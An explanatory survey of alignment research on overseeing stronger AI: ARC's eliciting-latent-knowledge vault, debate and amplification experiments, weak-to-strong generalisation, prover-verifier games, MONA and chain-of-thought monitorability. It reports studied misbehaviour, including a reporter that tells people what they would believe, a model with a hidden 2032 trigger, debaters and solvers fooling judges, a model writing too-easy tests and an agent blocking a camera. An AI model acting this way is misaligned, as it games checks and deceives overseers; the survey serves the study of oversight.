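In a book that records a million coin tosses, each entry takes 0.69 nats to write down and saves exactly 0.69 nats in predicting its own toss. The book therefore gives no net saving, however long it is, and it doesn't help predict any other toss. A learned skill with a long description can do better if each detail helps with many cases. But somebody still has to write the description down as Z, and people have to be able to use it.

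### When the text is long or hard to write

Finding a good Z may be much harder than training a network. Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights slightly, but the words in Z can't be changed slightly, and replacing one can ruin a sentence. Christiano and Barnes suggest having people propose hypotheses, training a model to imitate them, and searching among the model's proposals. This makes the search easier but may also restrict it to the kinds of ideas people have.

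Some knowledge may not fit into language at a reasonable length. Barnes points out that even dog breeds are probably easier to teach with examples than with words, though pictures could help. It is much less clear to her how to help a person understand instructions for predicting how a protein folds. In the study of the protein language model ESM-2, a model would need to store an estimated 4 billion numbers after compression, which would fill eight million pages at 500 numbers to a page.

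Christiano hoped that amplification or debate could handle such texts. Z might be a whole library, and two models would debate what to predict about x if everything in the library were true. The debaters would cite short passages, and the judge would read only those. The library would not have to exist in full, because another model could generate each passage on request.

This works better for using Z than for judging it. To label one photograph, a person needs only the entries on dogs that look similar. To estimate Prior(Z), people have to judge the library as a whole, because pages that are plausible separately may contradict one another. A library of a million pages has about 500 billion pairs of pages to compare. Debate might help here too, since an opponent could point out a contradiction, but the judge would still need to estimate a probability for the entire library.

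Christiano also conceded that a person who takes a few pages on trust may predict less well than one who has practised on the data for years. The Go professionals, for example, learned from the programs through years of practice, and a newcomer given the best possible Z of ordinary length would presumably not play as well as they do.

Even if people label the new examples well, the final model may not imitate them perfectly. A reader of the proposal pointed out that a model that very rarely gives a disastrous answer would probably get through training without giving one. Christiano agreed that the scheme limits only the average error and that something else has to deal with rare failures. He also expected an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to the invisible changes that fool ordinary classifiers.

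### Annotated networks and Microscope AI

Barnes considers making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, to avoid writing everything in words. One note might be that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears, and another that the last neuron responds to huskies. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. People could then run the network to label a photograph and use the notes to see whether it had detected a fluffy coat or a tail.

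She compares this with helping a blind person label photographs. Written instructions would be enormously long, because they would have to explain how to find edges from the brightness of each pixel. With detectors for ears, tails and coats, the person could do the task easily without knowing how the detectors worked. Part of the skill can therefore remain opaque, as long as people understand the parts that matter for the judgement.

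The notes also have to be true. Calling a snow detector a husky detector doesn't change how well the network does on D, so Barnes relies on Prior(Z) to prevent false notes. A person who saw that the "husky" neuron responded strongly to snow and hardly at all to ears or fur would find the note implausible. But this only works if people have expectations about how the parts should fit together. If a neuron adds up imperceptible differences in brightness across 10,000 pixels, its note could be accurate and a person would still have no idea whether it ought to indicate a patient's race.

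In 2022 Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, thought that Z would probably end up as a network's weights. The scheme would then resemble Microscope AI, an idea of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that Hubinger wrote up. In Barnes's paraphrase, people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge to do tasks themselves, with amplification if necessary, but never use the network directly. This is safer because nobody deploys anything that resembles an agent and people can examine each idea before they rely on it. In imitative generalisation the knowledge is meant to be readable from the start, whereas in Microscope AI people extract it from a finished network. Both require that a readable version of the knowledge exists.

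OpenAI gave the name Microscope to a collection of pictures showing what the neurons in several image classifiers respond to. Barnes reports that the team who made it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. The retinal teaching experiment, in which people learned features that researchers had found with the help of a network, was a small trial of the same approach.

### The vault

In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which made inaccessible information its main problem and renamed it "eliciting latent knowledge". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner searches for actions that lead to a good picture. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might involve holding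 a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief carries the real one away. The model must in some sense represent the trick, because it correctly predicts the picture.

To find out whether the diamond is still there, the owner adds a "reporter", a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations, and trains it on simple cases where people know what happened. A reporter that translates those calculations into human terms will get every answer right in these cases. So will a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two give different answers only when a trick is good enough to fool people, and the training cases include no such tricks. If the people who label the cases make a few mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the translator because it repeats them.

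To find training data that would distinguish the two, Christiano and colleagues considered having a person operate the vault and try to deceive observers. The operator knows which of, say, a hundred software weaknesses they used, while an observer might not think of it. But a reporter could answer correctly in every training case by checking for all hundred, and still miss a trick that depends on physics no person knows.

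The next idea was to expand what people know by having AI assistants help them do science. Amplification and debate are ways to train assistants that people can trust, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both methods work as intended. Even then, gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than any form of science would. In their example, training a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily take much more computation than training a more powerful AlphaFold. If the owner can use only a little more computation than it took to train the vault's model, people will not learn everything that model has learned, and tricks that exploit the gap will go unreported.

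### Is it only a matter of cost?

In August 2022 a reader of the report wrote that they had expected a fatal flaw in debate and amplification, and were surprised to find only an objection about competitiveness. They argued that a careful designer would give the reporter enough computation to keep up, or would have models debate the vault's actions instead of leaving the choice to an opaque planner. They also did not see why competitiveness should matter to someone protecting a diamond, who loses nothing if a friend's vault is cheaper.

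They were right that the counterexample doesn't establish impossibility. A coauthor of the report has since commented that helping people do science feels as if it would work with enough computation, but knew of no method that was certain to succeed, however much computation it used, except restricting the model to predicting what people would predict. People might also never discover some of what gradient descent finds.

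Giving the reporter more computation is also harder than it sounds, because the owner can't tell how much is enough. A reporter with too little still appears to answer every training question correctly. The shortage matters only when the planner finds a trick beyond people's improved understanding, and then nobody notices. Choosing the vault's actions by debate avoids this problem but gives up any advantage the opaque planner had, while thieves can still use any planner they like.

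The counterexample also needs testing, because Christiano and colleagues don't claim it is likely. In their approach, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case in which it fails. They accept that the counterexample would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they had seen no argument that showed this.

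The history of protein folding gives some support to their suggestion. Six years after AlphaFold 2, researchers could explain parts of what such networks do, but could not predict a fold from those explanations. However, small groups of people did that research, so we can't infer from it how much computation automated science would need. The comparison between science and gradient descent also overlooks that science supplied AlphaFold's training data and some of the ideas in its design.

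The size of the extra cost and how it grows are therefore unknown. A method that always costs ten times as much might be acceptable to a government or a cautious company, but not to a firm in a close race. If the factor rises with every improvement in the model, as Wei Dai feared for universality, the method soon becomes too expensive to use, even if it remains possible in principle.

Imitative generalisation was meant to close the gap by searching directly for the best account of the world, without going through science. Christiano and colleagues' separate counterexample is that the account that predicts best may not contain anything people would recognise as a diamond or a thief. If it describes only atoms, people who adopt it can predict every pixel of the video without knowing how to answer the owner's question. Or the account may use the same words with different meanings, which is worse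 if nobody notices.

They did not think this settled the matter, because understanding a finished model may be much easier than discovering for ourselves what it has learned. They imagined aliens who were simulating our universe and gave us the program. Working out its rules from inside the universe might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but by watching the program run, we might find within a few years which of its parts correspond to people and tables. The right correspondence might be obvious once we had it, but they wanted a procedure for recognising it, not just a hope that people would.

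### Explanations that nobody has to read

Since then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has largely stopped trying to put a model's knowledge into words and has instead sought explanations that a computer can find and use, whether or not a person can follow them. ARC earlier described this approach as combining mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a network, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as intended. A full proof about a large network is probably infeasible, so ARC looks for heuristic explanations. Like a proof, a heuristic explanation is derived from the network's weights, but it may rely on unproved assumptions, such as that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason for them to be related.

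The original hope was to detect when a model gets the usual result for an unusual reason. In training, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If a new plan produces the same picture in a way this explanation doesn't cover, the owner should be suspicious, even if nobody can say what the trick is. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of the centre's researchers, says that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

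According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of predicting a network's behaviour better than testing it on random inputs does. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) had described the earlier problem as sensible philosophically but difficult to connect to experiments on present-day models.

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails disastrously on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No test with present-day inputs would reveal the problem, but an analysis of the weights might.

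An example from number theory shows how such an analysis differs from testing. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. The usual estimate of the average score over all the numbers is (520 − 480)/1,000 = 0.04, which assumes that the remaining numbers resemble those checked.

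ARC's "mechanistic estimate" starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 1,000 checks then give information only about the numbers checked, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. That is much closer to the truth, which is almost zero. If the starting assumption were badly wrong, the estimate would be too, but ARC conjectures that there would then be a reason for the pattern and that a computer could use it to correct the estimate.

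An estimate derived from the weights addresses Wei Dai's objection to track records because it doesn't rely on inferring unseen behaviour from seen behaviour.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) offers one test of how far people can currently explain trained networks. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The researchers have spent the most time on networks trained to read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

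| Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Do the researchers understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network finds the lower of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive. The plane divides into six regions, each with its own coefficients a₀ and a₁. In four regions, the researchers showed that the sign is always right. In the other two, the answer would always be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

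ARC tests whether such an account is a complete explanation by adding up, in bits, how surprising each fact in it is. Checking ten signs and four magnitudes contributes 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients contribute 4, and two agreements to one part in 2¹¹ contribute 22, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if it contains no more surprise than selecting these weights from all the possible ones during training did. A long list of the network's answers would fail because every entry adds surprise. The measure therefore makes the barrier of description precise, using training to set how long an explanation may be.

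The network with 432 weights has far too many regions to go through one by one, so researchers looked for neurons with recognisable roles. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. They explained five of the 16 neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate. Readers who took up the challenge found more structure, including four neurons whose activity closely follows a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. But observing that a formula fits is not the same as deriving it from the weights. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described networks with dozens to hundreds of weights as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

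People can match the skill of these networks. Anyone can find the second-largest number in a list, and the researchers built a network by hand that does it with 99% accuracy. It is more accurate than the trained network, though it needs 22 neurons instead of 16. They still couldn't explain how the trained network gets its answers. An overseer with the same problem could use the handmade network instead, but that option doesn't exist for retinal images, because there is no handmade classifier with an AUC of 0.97.

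The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to read knowledge out of large models. The researchers had every weight, unlimited test inputs and a task they fully understood, and the network was about a millionth the size of a small modern language model. But ARC's standard is strict. A doctor or a chess coach would be content with a much rougher account of what a network responds to, and researchers have often produced accounts of that kind.

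### What ARC is betting on

So far, ARC's methods work best on untrained networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC, reports that the methods outperform sampling on wide networks with random weights but break down as the number of layers grows. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The organisers chose random networks as a tractable place to start, and call the same task remarkably hard for trained networks. Random weights are comparatively predictable because they behave like averages of many independent quantities. Training destroys that independence, and an explanation has to capture the structure that results.

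ARC's researcher admits that the centre's ideas about how to describe that structure are still half-baked. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case, and he writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". AlphaZero shows that a short description can be too slow to use. In principle, a short program can specify the whole network, since it needs only the rules of the game, the training algorithm and a starting seed, but running it means repeating the training. A useful description would have to be longer and much quicker to use, and ARC suspects that the right form is a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last. The retinal classifier has no equally short description, because the program would have to include the photographs.

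ARC would also like to watch the structure form during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything beyond what it does by studying its code for a reasonable time. If a finished network were scrambled this way, studying its weights would be useless, but someone who had recorded each step of training might still know how it worked. Relying on that record would give up one advantage of the story about the aliens, in which people receive only the finished program.

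In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes its research as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has an explanation. He considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can produce a skill, a similar search can produce an explanation of it. He thinks this is less than 50% likely.

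That second bet is nearly the reverse of the AlphaFold counterexample, and the man who proposed the counterexample now thinks explaining will more likely than not take too many resources. Still, the explanations he has in mind needn't make sense to people, so they might take fewer resources than the science in the counterexample. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and says that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

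If the approach succeeded, people would no longer need to follow the model's reasons. They would only need to specify which outcomes count as catastrophic, so that a computer could estimate how often the model causes them. Specifying these outcomes is easy for the vault, because everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be missing, but for a transit plan it is most of the original problem. The centre's researcher calls this task the most neglected part of the agenda.

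## Controlled experiments: weak overseers and stronger systems

Even if computers could find explanations that nobody has to read, people would still have to decide which transit plan is better, often knowing less than the system advising them. Researchers can study this situation by deliberately keeping an overseer ignorant while knowing the right answers themselves. The results depend heavily on what the overseer lacks. Someone else can supply the relevant part of a missing text or computation, but there may be nothing to hand over when the overseer lacks a judgement that the stronger system learned from data. Few experiments have tested that last case.

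### Amplification on random puzzles

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle, including the repeated shuffling described earlier. In another puzzle, a function gives every string of six bits a value of −1, 0 or 1. The model X must add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??. Each question mark can be 0 or 1, so 16 strings match this one. H fills in the first question mark both ways, asks X for the totals of 00?1?? and 01?1??, and adds them. When a pattern has no question marks, H looks up the string's value.

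A third puzzle is to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. H asks X for the best first step, compares X's suggestion with another candidate by asking how far each is from the destination, and keeps the closer one. X's guesses therefore improve gradually, even though nobody gives it the right route.

X needed at most a modest number of extra training steps compared with a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. For each task, the program that played H had to give between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. Following H's splits from top to bottom would have been inefficient on all five tasks, so X presumably found quicker ways to reach the same answers.

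A safe method that always needed only two or three times the resources of its rivals would be close to competitive. But X lacked only computation. The experimenters generated each function or network at random and gave X all of it, so X had all the information needed to determine the answer. The experiment included nothing like the link between sex and the retina, which nobody can work out from a single photograph.

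Random puzzles also made it easy to choose practice questions. X has to practise on every sub-question H might ask, as well as on the questions people care about. A program can generate the sub-questions for a puzzle, but for a transit plan somebody would have to anticipate them.

### An error that nobody can find

Two years later, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported on debates in which people took all the roles. Two debaters argued about a physics problem before a judge who knew less physics. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test. They also had to get at least one of several easier physics questions wrong, so that the real problems would be hard for them.

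Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater might use a vague term and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question one of that debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the term appeared, and expose any inconsistency. The team could not prevent one trick, which they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

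Logic provides a simple way to build an argument whose flaw is hard to find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new unsettled statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks twenty of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

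In physics, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if their answer is wrong. They argue for the sub-claim, say it supports the answer, and repeat. After enough rounds, either the claim they are defending happens to be true, or they have collected so many false assumptions that they can defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying.

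They also looked for a way to recognize these arguments. Length doesn't distinguish them, because honest arguments can be just as long. In two honest examples, the debaters had expanded less than half of the argument and already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, and few people can judge physics that precisely.

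The theorems about debate avoid the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the mistake. The experiments with people are weaker evidence than a theorem because they involved a small group of debaters. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

The judge in these debates could have reasoned out the missing knowledge, since physics textbooks derive such answers step by step. The honest debater, however, had no way to use their own expertise. Experts often see the answer quickly because of concepts they trust from experience, and those concepts may not help them find a flaw in an argument built from other ideas. An expert who has solved many physics problems may also distrust an argument because its approach feels messy, but the judge has no reason to accept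 that feeling. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. For knowledge that comes from patterns in data, they looked instead to an approach called learning the prior.

Amplification has the same weakness when H splits a question into sub-questions that X can't answer. Suppose H wants to know whether a 600-digit number is prime. If it isn't, it has a factor no larger than its square root, so H divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into a million ranges and asks X whether each contains a factor. If only one does and X can't find the factor, X answers "no" every time. It is right about 999,999 of the million ranges, but H wrongly concludes that the number is prime. X might even have answered the original question correctly, because a quick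 test can show that a number has factors without finding them.

X's answers would appear nearly perfectly accurate in an audit that sampled them. In the 2018 experiments, H returned a special symbol when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, but a million answers of "no" are consistent. X would have to recognise that it does not know. Otherwise, people cannot always tell a good way of splitting the question from a bad one without examining the whole tree, according to a reply to a reader of Barnes and Christiano.

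### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob says how likely each is to be true, so he can cast doubt on her argument without having to find the flaw. Alice must then choose a sub-claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim until a person judges the last one.

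Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that his figure is too low. Suppose her score is 1 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if it is false, minus Bob's 0.9. She then gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She gains nothing on average because she doesn't know which sub-claim is false either. In the theorem, Bob can achieve this against any Alice with a limited amount of extra computation.

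But a dishonest Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. To protect an honest Alice, the theorem assumes that her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the probability that its conclusion is wrong is at most ρε whenever each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be mistaken before the rest were no longer a majority of all the studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10.

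The difference grows with each level of the debate. If the argument has d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for a proof with ten essential steps at each level. Random variation in training could easily hide rewards this small. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

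The theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every sub-claim in her argument. A model that recognises the right answer from experience, but can't answer the questions in any argument a person could follow, has no guarantee of winning. The method is therefore safe but loses some skills. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also points out that an argument can be short when broken into steps an AI can judge, yet impossibly long when broken into steps people can judge. If each of a hundred steps expands into a hundred smaller ones, and each of those into another hundred, the version people can judge has a million steps.

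The July 2026 version of the paper on prover–estimator debate corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first complete test of the method with trained language models, using questions with checkable answers about long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but report that the incentives still went wrong.

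### Debates about something hidden

In the first debate experiment, in 2018, Irving and colleagues hid pictures of handwritten digits from the judge, a network that had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two players argued for different digits by revealing six pixels in total, it identified 88.9%.

In most later experiments, the debaters had read a story of several thousand words, and the judge had to answer a question about it without reading it. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard questions of this kind. But in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate at greater length, and their judges were right 84% of the time. When a single expert argued without an opponent, for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges were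 right 74% of the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. When weaker language models were the judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then found that judges become more accurate when debaters are trained by debating copies of themselves. An earlier attempt at training debaters had not shown an improvement in judges' accuracy.

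All of these judges lacked information they could not have worked out by thinking, such as the plot of a story they hadn't read. But the judges could understand the story's sentences, and the debaters in Khan's experiment could quote them, while a program checked that the quotations were genuine. A debater who knows that the gardener lied can quote the lie and the passage that contradicts it. Similarly, the judge of the handwritten digits already knew what pixels mean and only needed to see the right ones.

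A debater who relies on an intuition has no text to quote. In a debate over whether a retinal photograph comes from a man, one debater might point to a place where a blood vessel branches. The judge can see the branch but doesn't know what it implies. The debater could then cite the finding of Delavari and colleagues that men's vessels have more branching points. The labelled photographs would serve as the hidden text, and the judge could check a small part of it. This works for cues that somebody has named and measured. If the debater's confidence comes from thousands of tiny differences in brightness, the most it can honestly say is that the photograph looks male and that it has been right before, and an opponent with an equally good record could say that the photograph looks female.

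Debate could still help when the judge has everything needed to answer but reasons badly. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with weak language models as judges. Debate beat direct answering when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden. *When does debate help a weak judge?* later tested problems in code, logic and mathematics. Its judges did just as well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening speech as they did when the debaters went on to answer each other. In theory, debate is powerful because such exchanges narrow a dispute to one small point. But the critic in this study was free to agree with the solution, so the debaters were not always opponents.

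In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition mathematics problems. When a language model judged the solutions directly, the scores it gave kept rising during training, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell because the solver had learned to get wrong solutions past the judge. When an opponent criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy rose higher and levelled off instead of falling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers.

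The opponent learned to fool the judge too. It wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The team had to limit the length of the opponent's criticism, because the solver's accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit. In their plan for future systems, people would write the rules of the debate and audit the results, but would not judge individual answers. That departs from the original idea of amplification, in which every answer comes from a person's judgement.

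### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. The small model represents a human supervisor with no arguments or helpers to draw on, and the large model represents a system that knows more than people do. The large model's knowledge came from data, so the experiment is closer to the problem of learned competence than the puzzles or the debates about hidden texts are.

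To measure success, they also trained the large model on correct labels and treated its score as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 84%, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels gets 72%, the PGR is 12/24, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

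The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels.

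Results were much worse on chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move in a position. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% only when the student and supervisor were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. The student did worse still at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment training, where PGR was roughly 10%.

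Burns and colleagues suggest that a weak supervisor succeeds when the student already has the relevant concept and only has to recognise that the labels refer to it. A large language model has presumably learned what a favourable review is, so mostly correct labels are enough to identify that concept. The chess results may mean that the student did not already have a concept of the best move. If so, the student learned something new from the correct labels used to set the ceiling, and a supervisor that does not know the right moves cannot teach them.

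In chess, Burns and colleagues improved PGR, especially for the largest students, by training in smaller steps. The weak model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, with two intermediate models before the largest. The same procedure helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences. Iterated amplification relies on similar small steps, but these experiments didn't involve splitting questions or reasoning about answers.

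Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may overstate how well people could supervise superhuman systems. First, the large models had learned from text by people, so they had seen human-level performance on many tasks. A skill beyond any person would have no such examples and might be harder to draw out. Second, a future model may be much better at predicting what people would say than these students were at predicting a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, but they still copied some. With unlimited data, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, like the human simulator in the story of the vault, would have a PGR of zero.

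*Trust Functions*, a June 2026 successor, trains a filter to estimate how far to trust each of a weak teacher's labels, then trains the student only on the most trusted ones. It again used chess puzzles. One small teacher scored only 6.9 on the puzzles, yet a student about 23 times its size scored 38.1 after training on its unfiltered labels. With the filter, students in this model family closed essentially all of the remaining gap to students trained on correct answers. Across eight teacher-student pairs from two families, students trained with the filter did better than those trained on correct answers in four cases and nearly as well in one. The filter was less reliable with the second family.

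So weak labels in chess look more promising than they did in 2023. However, the filter learned to identify reliable labels by training on puzzles with known solutions. An overseer could train such a filter wherever some answers are available and the harder cases resemble the easier ones. In the vault, nobody has examples of tricks that fool everyone, so the filter would have to recognise a kind of bad label that was absent from its training data. Researchers have also begun to automate the search for such methods, and Anthropic has had its model Claude look for better ways to use weak models as teachers.

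### The price of staying understandable

One can require the stronger system to stay within what the overseer can follow, instead of strengthening the overseer. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured the tradeoff in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its written solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them.

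They then trained this model (the prover) together with a much smaller one (the verifier), which had to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In some rounds the prover had to be helpful and give a correct solution that the verifier accepted. In others it had to be sneaky and get a wrong solution accepted. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their judgements, and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

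The prover also solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A developer could avoid this loss by training one model to find solutions and another to rewrite them clearly. The second model would need its own check, because its clear solution might differ from the one the first model used. School mathematics is the easiest case, since every problem has a solution that a person can follow. A developer who insisted on written reasons for sorting retinal photographs would have to accept a much less accurate classifier.

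*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, limits what a model can learn from success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If an odd chess move leads to a win forty moves later, training makes that move more likely, whether or not anyone understands it. In MONA, each step gets only its immediate reward plus an overseer's score for how promising it looks. The overseer can think far ahead but scores the step before seeing the outcome, and later results don't change the score.

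In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the overseer scored the tests before any program existed, so easy tests brought no benefit and the model did not learn to write them. In another experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched, and was supposed to stop after the first box. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera's view and continue, while MONA did not. The overseer didn't have to notice either trick, because MONA never rewarded a first step for making the trick possible.

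But the same rule excludes good strategies that nobody foresees. An overseer who had to score AlphaZero's extra bishop move without seeing the line that followed would probably have preferred the direct move. The better the overseer's foresight, the less the system loses. Amplification or debate could improve that foresight, but only for plans whose merits somebody can work out in advance. An overseer would give a move no credit for resembling moves that tended to work in millions of games unless the overseer had learned the same pattern.

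### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a good deal of deliberation to read without a legibility tax. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Ordinary progress in training seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better before further training can also solve more problems without writing out steps, and that some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make it easier for a model to control its written reasoning. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect measures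 of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

Distillation has a similar effect by design, since X learns only H's final answers. A person could still recover the reasoning by rerunning the amplified process, because the answer X learned came from how H split the question. But a model that has learned to solve a problem silently may never have had written reasoning to recover. Even if it can write out steps on request, nobody knows whether they are the ones it used.

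### Judging research proposals

An amplification system that did scientific work would need helpers who can tell a promising idea from a poor one. Researchers acquire much of this judgement by watching projects succeed and fail, although they can also argue about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how much of this judgement language models have, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. For each pair, a model must identify the proposal that experienced researchers prefer.

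The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With 92 pairs, guessing would give 50%, plus or minus about 5 points, so the result is only weak evidence that even the best model does better than chance. Models do poorly here even though they can prove major theorems. In mathematics they can learn from computer-checked proofs, but few research proposals come with a record of how well they would have worked.

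The benchmark has no such record either. Anthropic explains that human judgement is the only standard for tasks this hard to verify, and that people often disagree, so the researchers looked for cases where they agree. Judges could discuss their differences before revising their scores, and the researchers kept only strongly held preferences. Discussion helped produce agreement, which suggests that people can put some of their reasons into words. But it could also lead a group to share a mistake, and nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which was better.

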